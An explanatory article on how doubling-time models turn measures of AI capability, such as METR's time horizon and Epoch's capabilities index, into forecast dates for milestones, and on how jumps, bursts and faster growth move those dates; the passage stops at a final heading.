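# Does moving AI progress forward bring a capability milestone closer? Doubling-time models of AI progress

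## What is a doubling-time model, and how does it give a date?

A doubling-time model forecasts a quantity that doubles at regular intervals. Biologists use it for bacteria in a dish, and chip makers used it for decades for the number of transistors on a chip. AI forecasters pick a measure of what AI systems can do, estimate how long it takes to double, choose a level that would matter in practice, and count the doublings between the best current system and that level. Multiplying that count by the doubling time gives the time it should take to reach that level, and adding this to the current system's date gives the forecast date.

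Such forecasts influence public debate. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the best-known chart of AI progress with helping to catalyse the campaign for a slowdown. The same arithmetic helps to work out how far a milestone's date moves when companies or governments push AI progress forward or hold it back. The answer depends on the kind of growth, and steady doubling is the simplest kind.

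### From a doubling time to a date

The doubling time, D, is the time a measure of capability takes to double. If the measure stands at H0 today, then after a time t it stands at

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D).

The threshold is the level whose arrival date the forecaster wants to know, and reaching it is the milestone. Setting H(t) equal to the threshold and solving for t gives the remaining time, the time still to pass before the milestone:

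remaining time = D × log2(threshold / present level).

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the present level. If the threshold is 64 times the present level and capability doubles every four months, six doublings remain, since 64 = 2^6, and the milestone is 24 months away. The threshold looks distant for most of that time because capability reaches only an eighth of it after 12 months and half of it after 20 months.

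An error in the doubling time D changes the wait for the milestone proportionally, so a doubling time of five months instead of four turns 24 months into 30. An error in a level has less effect because the date depends on the level's logarithm. With a four-month doubling time, a threshold twice as high adds four months, whether the milestone is two years away or ten.

### METR's time horizon

Most of these forecasts now use a measure from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take on tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. On tasks it completes, an AI system is typically several times faster than a person, according to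 METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian count about four attempts per task, and report that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

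Each AI system then attempts the same tasks several times, and an automatic scorer marks every run as a success or a failure. For each system METR fits a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α is higher for more capable systems, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log2(t) = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β). The horizon at 80% reliability is the shorter task length where p = 0.8 on the same curve.

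The method depends on the time a task takes humans being a good guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this time strongly predicts whether AI succeeds. For any single task, though, it is only a rough guide. OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, a range close to METR's first estimate of its horizon. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

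METR then estimates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. This method doesn't use a theory of AI progress. For systems released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fits much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. It also rejects an S-curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so the data put almost no constraint on the ceiling.

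In January 2026 METR (2026) published estimates from an enlarged set of tasks, alongside those from the old set:

| Systems released | Doubling time, old suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, new suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the earliest systems) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months. In the middle row, the doubling time is a fifth shorter for mostly the same AI systems, after METR revised its tasks and moved to new software for running them. METR attributes the shifts in its horizon estimates mainly to the tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share to the software. The figures are not final, since METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements that March.

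Later estimates of the doubling time are near four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the chart as it stood before November 2026. That month METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

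### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's horizon covers one family of tasks, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score. Both draw on item-response theory, a branch of statistics that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. METR ties ability to an outside unit, human working time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that working without such a unit lets Epoch merge many tests but makes its score harder to interpret.

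Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As with degrees on a thermometer, the differences between these scores are meaningful but their ratios are not. The single score also hides differences between fields, such as software engineering, where Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167.

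The best ECI score rises by roughly the same number of points each year, so a forecaster can estimate the remaining time by dividing the gap in points by the points gained per year, without taking a logarithm. A steady slope on the ECI serves the same purpose as a steady doubling time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that links the two scales. Among the systems METR has measured, a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, six doublings equal 30 points, which take 24 months at 15 points a year, the same as six doublings at four months each. The rule is a correlation in past data, and the way the index is built doesn't guarantee that it will hold for later systems.

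Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

### From 16 hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose the threshold is a working month of 167 hours, one twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. The ratio is 167/16, or about 10.4, and log2(10.4) is about 3.4 doublings. The date then depends on which of METR's doubling times the forecaster believes:

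| Doubling time | Remaining time | Milestone, counted from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 10 months | March 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | June 2027 |
| 7 months | about 24 months | spring 2028 |

All three rows share a starting point and a threshold, so the whole spread of 14 months comes from the doubling time.

A METR staff member ran into this problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. When Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours, the trend since 2019 (a little under two doublings a year) implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview was at 16 hours or more by May, and by November the best systems were at about a working week on METR's new suite. The forecast was too low because the doubling time was too long. If a working week is 40 hours, the best systems are now about two doublings from a working month, which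 would take a little over seven months at 3.6 months each. That estimate would also be too long if each doubling took less time than the one before, a pattern known as superexponential growth.

### How far the measurements can carry a date

The starting point of that example is uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used in May, because the suite had too few long tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Even for Opus 4.5, with an estimate of 320 minutes, the confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings. Since 16 hours is a lower bound, the remaining time in each row of the table is an upper bound at that row's pace. If the true figure was 32 hours, each row would need one fewer doubling. The November suite covers longer tasks, but according to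 Faisal most of its human times are estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in human task times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, a 10% change in the doubling time would move the 13.5-month forecast by a little over a month, and the shift in horizons would move it by almost five. The doubling time itself could also be off if METR's harder tasks went to stronger engineers, a bias that remains untested.

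Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They also find that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises by almost the same amount with each doubling. This is mildly reassuring for a forecast that starts at 16 hours, though the data includes the fewest tasks at the longest lengths.

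The forecaster also has to decide what "can do a month of work" means. An employee would usually be expected to succeed more than half the time. At 80% reliability, the horizon of Mythos Preview was about four hours according to Naam, at least two doublings below its 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, requiring 80% reliability therefore delays the one-month milestone by about eight months. The field of work matters even more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR reports similar exponential trends across fields but different absolute horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. At the same four-month pace, each factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months.

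Test tasks are also tidier than jobs. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check, and their human times are for newcomers who lack context. In November, METR added work that calls for judgment, asking models to design new AI evaluations. The results were weaker, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Epoch gave six systems real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two systems at the top of the ECI.

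OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports internal figures in which the estimated success of the company's agents on two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Despite this fast progress, the 50% horizon on this work is still a few hours at most, compared with a week on METR's suite. Naam puts the real-work horizon at 80% success at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that start from the ECI and convert to METR's scale are 33 and 41 times higher. Part of that gap depends on whose working time is measured, since a specialist who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time a newcomer takes. Naam argues that this cannot account for the whole gap.

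The gap's effect on a forecast depends on whether it stays constant. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, real work would reach any given threshold about 20 months after the test tasks do, and the doubling time would still be right. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend. If that continues, real work has a longer doubling time than the test tasks, and a date taken from METR's trend will be too early, with a larger error for more distant thresholds.

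## If the whole curve moves six months forward, does the milestone come six months sooner?

Suppose a forecaster has chosen a measure, a doubling time and a threshold, and AI developers then get six months ahead of the forecast. If every later system appears six months earlier than it would have, capability also reaches the milestone threshold six months earlier. The curve has moved without changing shape, so the time between any two levels of capability stays the same. If the climb from today's level to the threshold would have taken 24 months, it still takes 24 months, but it ends six months earlier because it started six months earlier.

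### Moving the curve forward and lifting it up

If the original curve is H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D), a curve that is s months ahead has, at time t, the level that the original would reach at time t + s:

H(t + s) = H0 × 2^((t + s)/D) = 2^(s/D) × H(t).

Moving an exponential curve forward by a time s multiplies it by a constant factor, 2^(s/D), where D is the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, a curve that is six months ahead is higher by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, at every date. On a logarithmic chart, exponential growth is a straight line, and sliding a sloping line to the left produces the same line as lifting it. A six-month shift that starts today is therefore the same as a jump today by a factor of about 2.8.

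The equation also gives the value of a jump in months. If capability jumps by a factor k, then k = 2^(s/D), and solving for s gives the head start:

s = D × log2(k).

In the common example, a fourfold jump equals two doublings, or 8 months of progress, which leaves 16 of the 24 months. Counting the remaining doublings gives the same result, because the threshold was 64 times the level before the jump and is 16 times the level after it, which leaves four doublings of four months each.

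The threshold doesn't appear in the formula, so a jump brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months. A threshold of 1,024 times the present level is ten doublings, or 40 months, away, and the fourfold jump would cut this to 32 months. The head start stays at eight months even though the gap in capability widens. Capability is at 4 instead of 1 just after the jump, and at 32 instead of 8 a year later.

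The doubling time does appear in the formula. The same jump is worth more months where growth is slow, because ordinary progress would have taken longer to produce it:

| Jump in capability | Head start if the doubling time is 4 months | Head start if it is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 17 days | about 1 month |
| 20% | about 1 month | just under 2 months |
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months |
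| 4 times | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 23 months |

METR used the same arithmetic in 2025 when it estimated that even a tenfold error in the measured horizons would change the arrival time by only around two years. This matches the last row of the table at a seven-month doubling time. A measurement error changes the forecast but not when the milestone arrives, though the factor converts into months in the same way.

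In a later note, METR (2026) advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, because the measurements are so imprecise. The table shows that even a real margin of that size could change a date only slightly.

The formula can also convert a recent gain into months ahead of trend. According to METR, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its March 2025 paper. Sixfold growth is 2.6 doublings, which would have taken 18 months at the seven-month pace. By January 2026, AI was therefore about nine months ahead of the trend in that paper. If growth had then gone back to a seven-month doubling time, every later milestone would have come about nine months early, but if the doubling time has fallen for good, the lead keeps growing.

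On the ECI, a jump of ten points is worth eight months if the best score normally rises by 15 points a year.

### Three ways to say how close the milestone is

People who disagree about whether a speed-up brings a milestone closer may be talking about different quantities. One is the date of the milestone. Another is the remaining time counted from today. A third is the remaining time counted from a given level of capability, for example from the day when the best system reaches eight times today's level. The table compares them in the common example, with today as month 0 and the old level as 1:

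| | No change | Curve moves six months forward | Fourfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level just after the change | 1 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Capability reaches level 8 | month 12 | month 6 | month 4 |
| Date of the milestone (level 64) | month 24 | month 18 | month 16 |
| Remaining time from today | 24 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| Remaining time from level 8 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

The bottom row matters for work that has to wait for a certain level. If engineers can only test a safeguard on systems at level 8, they have 12 months to do it before the threshold in all three cases. Work that could start today loses six of its 24 months in the second column and eight in the third.

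The bottom row would change if it started from a level that the jump skips. Capability would otherwise take eight months to go from level 1 to level 4, but the jump removes those months, so nobody could study a system at level 2 before one at level 4 exists. The time between two levels stays the same only when both lie above the jump.

The remaining time also shrinks simply because time passes. If nothing unusual happens, a milestone that is 24 months away today will be 18 months away in six months, and a six-month shift would give the same figure today. A fall from 24 to 18 is therefore evidence of a speed-up only if it happens in less than six months, which is easier to see by comparing forecast dates. A forecast of month 24 already assumes that better systems will come out before then. When one arrives on schedule and is as good as expected, the forecast date shouldn't move, however impressive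 the system is.

An on-schedule release can still make the forecaster more confident in the predicted date, even though the date doesn't change. Suppose the trend has to survive three more generations of systems and has an 80% chance of surviving each. Its chance of surviving all three is 51%. Once the first generation has come out on trend, the trend's chance of surviving the other two is 64%.

### Why the climb takes just as long

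Exponential growth is often described as memoryless. Over any period of length u, capability grows by the factor

H(t + u) / H(t) = 2^(u/D),

and the starting time t has dropped out. Six doublings take 24 months from level 1, and they take 24 months from level 4. If someone rescaled the chart so that the present level was always 1 and erased the dates, nobody could tell at what point in the process the chart began.

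Future growth therefore depends on the present level, not on how capability got there. For example, two countries might both have their best AI systems at level 1 today, one after steady doubling and the other after a jump last month from far behind. If both now double every four months, both will reach level 64 in 24 months.

A common mistake is to count the same gain twice. Suppose capability jumped fourfold last year, and a forecaster measures today's level and finds that the threshold is six doublings, or 24 months, away. That forecast already includes the jump because it starts from today's level. Without the jump, the threshold would be 32 months away, so taking another eight months off the 24 would count the jump twice.

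### Does a speed-up then change nothing?

The argument that it changes nothing starts from a true premise. From any given level, the climb to the threshold takes the same time whether capability reaches that level early or late. The argument then concludes that reaching the level early can't affect the milestone. But the date of the milestone is the sum of two parts:

date of the milestone = date on which capability reaches the level + time from that level to the threshold.

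In a memoryless model, the time from level 4 to the milestone is the same whenever capability reaches level 4. A speed-up only changes how soon it gets there. Without a jump, capability reaches level 4 in month 8 and the milestone 16 months later, in month 24. With a fourfold jump, capability is at level 4 today and still needs 16 months, so it reaches the milestone in month 16, eight months sooner.

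The argument works if the threshold moves with the present level. If the milestone is "systems 64 times as capable as the best ones now available", a fourfold jump raises the target from 64 to 256, and the wait is still 24 months. Changing the present level can't shorten the wait for a fixed number of further doublings. But thresholds in AI forecasts are usually fixed. For example, a working month is 167 hours of human labour regardless of what AI can do today. The forecaster should check that nobody has redefined the threshold after the jump, for instance by switching from month-long tasks to year-long ones because month-long tasks no longer seem impressive.

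The argument is also partly right if the speed-up reduces later progress, because growth after the jump is then slower than it would have been. But that is a claim about what drives growth, and it doesn't follow from the growth being exponential.

### Growth that isn't exponential

Steady doubling makes the algebra short, but the main result doesn't need it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on what might happen when AI speeds up AI research by Ord (2026), starts from a much wider class of growth laws:

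dA/dt = f(A).

Here A is the level of capability and f(A) is the speed at which it grows. This is level-driven growth, because the speed depends only on the level. Growth is exponential when f(A) is proportional to A. The law also covers growth that slows down as capability rises and growth that outpaces any exponential.

To find how long the climb takes, Ord divides it into small gains. At level A, a gain of dA takes a time of dA/f(A), since time is distance divided by speed. Adding up these times gives the whole climb from A0 to A1:

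time from A0 to A1 = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to A1.

The integral doesn't depend on the date, so growing from A0 to A1 takes the same time whenever it starts. If developers reach A0 six months early, they reach A1 six months early too. A jump from A0 to a level B between A0 and A1 saves exactly the time that growth from A0 to B would have taken, because the time from B to A1 stays the same.

Ord also requires f(A) to be positive at every level. If f(A) fell to zero at some level below the threshold, ordinary growth would never take capability past that level. The benefit of a jump over it could not be measured in months, because without the jump the milestone would never arrive. The integral also stops working if growth is partly calendar-driven, since f then depends on the date as well as the level.

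Within level-driven growth, a jump at a given moment brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months, as it does with an exponential. The exponential is special in that the saving is the same wherever on the curve the jump happens. With f(A) = A × ln(2)/D, the integral from A0 to k × A0 is D × log2(k), and A0 cancels out. For other laws it doesn't cancel. The next table uses a family of laws that Ord discusses, in which f(A) is proportional to A raised to a power r. In each row the constant is chosen so that the climb from 1 to 64 takes 24 months, and the columns give the months saved by a fourfold jump at different points on the way:

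| Growth law | Jump from 1 to 4 | Jump from 4 to 16 | Jump from 16 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 (a straight line) | 1.1 | 4.6 | 18.3 |
| r = 1/2 (quadratic growth) | 3.4 | 6.9 | 13.7 |
| r = 1 (steady doubling) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| r = 2 (much faster than exponential) | 18.3 | 4.6 | 1.1 |

Each row adds up to 24 months because the three jumps together skip the whole climb. If growth is a straight line, an early fourfold jump saves little time, since it covers only three of the 63 units to the threshold. When r = 2, most of the 24 months are spent at the slow early levels, so an early jump saves 18 months. To tell how many months a new method saved by making AI "four times better", a forecaster needs to know which row applies.

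A lead in months can also last while the proportional lead in capability fades. In the first row, capability rises by 2.6 units a month. Just after a jump from 1 to 4, it is four times as high as it would have been. Ten months later it is at 30 instead of 27, or 11% higher, but each later level still comes 1.1 months early. Someone who compared only the levels would conclude that the jump had almost worn off, even though the lead in months hasn't shrunk. Steady doubling is the only case in this family where both the ratio of levels and the lead in months stay constant.

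### Releases come in steps

AI systems come out one at a time, so the best available capability rises in steps, which a smooth curve only approximates. Ord makes this point about the feedback loops in AI research, which may take months or years to complete, and defines the doubling time for a single step as the step's duration divided by the number of doublings it contains. For example, if a system comes out six months after its predecessor and is 2.8 times as capable, that is about one and a half doublings, so the doubling time is about four months.

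The steps affect how much a head start changes the date of a particular milestone. Suppose a developer releases a system every six months, each 2.8 times as capable as the last. The levels are 1 today, then 2.8, 8, 23 and 64 in month 24. A twofold jump today doubles all of them, so the system in month 18 is at 45, still short of the threshold. The milestone stays in month 24, although the formula predicts that it will come four months sooner. A fourfold jump puts the system in month 18 at 91, over the threshold, and saves six months rather than the predicted eight.

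The formula is still right on average across thresholds. With the twofold jump, the mean saving over many thresholds is four months, although a threshold of 40 would come six months early and a threshold of 64 wouldn't move at all. If the developer moved the release dates forward by six months, every threshold would come exactly six months early. If release dates are fixed, though, a small jump may save no time for a given milestone, or it may save a whole release cycle if the threshold was just above what an earlier release could reach.

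### The other memoryless exponential

The word "memoryless" comes from probability theory, where it describes waiting for an event that has the same chance of happening in every period. If T is the waiting time, then

P(T > s + t, given T > s) = P(T > t).

After a wait of s without the event, the chance of waiting at least another t is the same as it was at the start. This distribution is called exponential because the chance that the event still hasn't happened shrinks by a constant factor in each period. Unlike a model of exponential growth in capability, it has no capability level that rises towards a threshold, so confusing the two leads to the wrong answer about speed-ups.

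Suppose a breakthrough has a 1 in 24 chance of happening each month. The expected wait is 24 months, the same as in the common example. If six months pass without the breakthrough, the expected wait is still 24 months, so the expected date moves from month 24 to month 30. With steady doubling, only 18 months would remain. In the waiting model, months of failed work don't raise the chance of a breakthrough, so researchers are no closer after six months than when they began.

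A capability gain shortens this wait only if it raises the monthly chance. If better tools raise the chance from 1 in 24 to 1 in 12, the expected wait falls from 24 months to 12. If the chance stays at 1 in 24, the expected wait is still 24 months, even if benchmark scores quadruple. In this setting, it can be correct to claim that reaching today's level early gains nothing.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is a well-known forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks. It builds on the waiting model by treating the search for AGI as a series of trials. Each trial has the same unknown chance of success, which the forecaster has to estimate from the failures so far (Epoch AI, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, 2022).

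The estimated probability of the event therefore falls as time passes without it. If the forecaster starts with an estimate of 1 in 100 and gives it the least weight in Epoch AI's example, 100 failures lower it to 1 in 200. With more weight on the starting estimate, the same failures lower it only to 1 in 110. In Davidson's model, years without AGI are evidence that AGI is hard, whereas in a growth model, years of progress bring the threshold closer even before it is reached.

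Whether a speed-up helps depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson uses three definitions and gives each a third of the weight. In the first, a trial is a calendar year, so extra effort can't make trials happen sooner. In the second, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent so far, and in the third, it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. In 2021, his central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power.

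If each 1% increase in computing power counts as a trial, a fourfold jump brings about 139 trials forward at once. If computing power doubles every four months and each month's growth has a 1 in 24 chance of success, the jump provides eight months of chances in one day. There is a 29% chance that one of them succeeds immediately, and otherwise the expected wait is 24 months again. The average wait therefore falls from 24 months to about 17, a saving of about seven months, close to the eight saved under steady growth. This result relies on the strong assumption that one very large training run is equivalent to many smaller advances.

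The constant chance is the weakest part of the waiting model. Epoch AI notes that if the trials began in antiquity, an ancient inventor would have had the same yearly chance of building AGI as a modern laboratory. Davidson reduces the problem by giving early years less weight. An extension of his model drops the constant chance and treats AGI as requiring success at several separate tasks. Another weakness he lists is that the framework ignores evidence of how close AI is to AGI. A constant chance is more plausible for a short search in which each attempt is much like the last, such as testing materials for a light-bulb filament, than for a technology whose prerequisites take decades to develop.

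If the chance of a breakthrough rises with capability, a speed-up can bring the breakthrough closer. Suppose a breakthrough is impossible until AI reaches level 16, and has a 1 in 8 chance in each month after that. In the common example, capability reaches level 16 in month 16, and the breakthrough comes on average eight months later, in month 24. Moving the curve six months forward brings level 16 to month 10 and the expected breakthrough to month 18, which saves the full six months. If the chance is already substantial today and rises only slowly, the same shift saves less than six months, and almost nothing if the chance is nearly constant.

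## How does a one-off jump differ from a faster pace?

A one-off jump brings a milestone forward by the same number of months whether the milestone is two years away or ten. If growth speeds up and stays faster, more distant milestones move forward by more. So even if AI progress has doubled in speed, it is hard to predict when a milestone will be reached without knowing how long the higher speed will last.

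### Jump, burst and faster pace

Suppose R months remain at the old pace. A jump worth s months cuts the remaining time to R − s.

A burst is a period of faster growth that ends. If capability grows at m times the old pace for w months, it makes m × w months of ordinary progress in that time. It therefore comes out of the burst with

head start = (m − 1) × w.

In the common example, doubling the pace for six months cuts the doubling time from four months to two. Capability doubles three times and reaches level 8 in month 6 instead of month 12. The last three doublings take 12 months at the old pace, so the milestone comes in month 18, six months early. From month 6 on, the curve is the same as if capability had jumped by a factor of 2.8 at the start. The formula assumes that the burst ends before the milestone. At double pace the milestone comes in month 12, so a burst longer than 12 months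 saves no extra time.

With a lasting faster pace, the R months shrink to R/m, which gives

saving = R × (1 − 1/m).

A pace 10% faster saves about two of the 24 months, doubling the pace saves 12, and tripling it saves 16. Even a tenfold pace saves less than 22, because no speed-up can save more than the whole wait.

The table shows the months saved for nearer and farther thresholds:

| Threshold | Wait at the old pace | Fourfold jump | Double pace for six months | Double pace for good |
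|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times today's level | 16 months | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 64 times | 24 months | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 1,024 times | 40 months | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| 32,768 times | 60 months | 8 | 6 | 30 |

### When a faster pace beats a jump

A faster pace saves more than a jump when R × (1 − 1/m) is greater than s. Solving for R gives the break-even rule:

R > s × m/(m − 1).

A fourfold jump brings a milestone eight months closer. A doubled pace saves the same amount of time when the milestone is 16 months away, which is why the two tie in the first row of the table. Smaller increases in pace need much longer to catch up. A pace 25% faster beats the jump only if the milestone is more than 40 months away, and a pace 10% faster only if it is more than 88 months away. For a milestone two years away, the fourfold jump saves more time than a modest lasting increase in the growth rate.

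A pace m times as fast starts with no lead and gains m − 1 months on the old schedule every month. At double pace, capability matches the fourfold jump after eight months, with both at level 16. A forecaster who measured capability only in month 8 couldn't tell the two apart, even though the milestone is still eight months away after the jump and only four at double pace. A measurement in month 4 would have distinguished them, because capability would have been at level 8 after the jump and level 4 at double pace.

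Real data rarely separates a one-time jump from a faster pace this clearly. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 135 days in 2025, down from about 185 in 2024, but noted that the data also fitted a one-time jump when OpenAI released its o3 model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi grants that data from public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

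### Level effects, growth effects and Ord's speed-ups

Economists make the same distinction about national income. A level effect moves a country to a higher path without changing its long-run growth rate, while a growth effect changes the rate itself. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, saving a larger share of income has a level effect. The country grows faster for a while as it builds up machinery, then returns to its old rate on a higher path. In later models, such as Paul Romer's, a policy that expands research can raise the growth rate permanently.

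When growth is slow, a faster pace can take a very long time to catch up with a one-off jump. In an economy growing at 2% a year, a one-off 10% jump in income is worth just under five years of growth. A policy that instead raised growth from 2% to 2.2% would need about 49 years to produce the same income.

Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws the line for the whole future of humanity. His curve v(t) measures the value of humanity at each moment, which could be total happiness minus suffering, for example. An advancement shifts the future part of the curve to the left by a fixed time δ, and a speed-up compresses it by a factor γ:

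advancement: v*(t) = v(t + δ)

speed-up: v*(t) = v(γ × t).

With a speed-up of 1%, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. The lead grows from one year to ten, whereas after an advancement it stays at δ. Neither definition requires exponential growth. In Ord's formula, an advancement happens instantly, but he expects a real one to build up over a period about as long as δ, so "advancement" covers both a jump and a burst.

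Ord also works out what each change would be worth if the future lasts a fixed time T, for instance until the sun burns out:

value of an advancement ≈ (final value − present value) × δ

value of a speed-up ≈ (final value − average value) × (1 − 1/γ) × T.

The second line contains the saving from a faster pace, R × (1 − 1/m), with the whole future in place of the remaining time. T doesn't appear in the first line, so a longer future makes an advancement more valuable only if humanity also reaches higher levels. These results change if the end of humanity also comes earlier, as it might if a dangerous technology caused it. Humanity would then pass through the same levels in less time, so both an advancement and a faster pace would make a good future worse.

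The comparison also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Ord points out that if a speed-up was bound to happen, whoever causes it has only brought it forward, so their contribution is an advancement. He thinks this is probably true of farming, which people developed independently in at least five parts of the world. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so it may have been a speed-up.

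A discovery that permanently doubles the pace can therefore still save little time. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that does this, and a rival would have found it six months later. With it, the milestone in the common example comes in month 12. Without the laboratory's discovery, capability grows at the old pace for six months, and the remaining 18 months of progress take nine at the doubled pace, so the milestone comes in month 15. The discovery saves three months, and would save the same if the milestone were 40 months away. In general, the saving is w × (1 − 1/m), where w is the time until someone else would have made the discovery.

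### Errors in the level, the threshold and the rate

An error in measuring today's level shifts a forecast date by as much as a real jump of the same size would. A tenfold error moves every date by the same 13 months if the doubling time is four months. METR estimated a shift of roughly two years when the doubling time was seven months.

An error in the threshold works the same way. If a forecaster assumes the milestone requires AI to manage one-year tasks, but it actually requires three-year tasks, the forecast is short by 1.6 doublings, or about six months with a four-month doubling time.

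An error in the doubling time behaves like a change of pace, so its effect on the forecast grows with the distance to the milestone. A doubling time of five months instead of four adds six months to a 24-month forecast and 15 months to a 60-month one. A tenfold error in the level shifts the forecast by about 13 months at a four-month doubling time, which is the larger effect unless the threshold is more than 13 doublings away. METR's estimate is more reassuring for distant milestones than for near ones, because 13 months is a tolerable error in a ten-year forecast but more than half of the wait in the common example.

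Soon after the release of GPT-5, Redwood Research projected that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in four years, given a doubling time of 170 days. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would have required an average doubling time of 96 days. Four years at 170 days per doubling is about 8.6 doublings, so each day cut from the doubling time brought the date forward by more than a week.

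A forecast from August 2026 is simple enough to test all three errors. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three authors work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo runs. Their simplest model uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady interval. Subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1 means no speed-up.

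According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes about 21 months. The other rows change one number at a time, using alternatives that the project mentions:

| Assumption | Remaining time from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
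| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 months |
| Threshold of 32, the median in the project's full model | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from staff surveys after a correction | 15 months |

The forecast is most sensitive to the present level of uplift. At an uplift of 1.04, AI adds 0.04, which is 25 times less than the 1 it adds at an uplift of 2, so reaching 2 takes 4.6 doublings. Better measurements of how much AI helps programmers today would improve this forecast more than a closer estimate of the threshold.

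### If nobody knows where the threshold is

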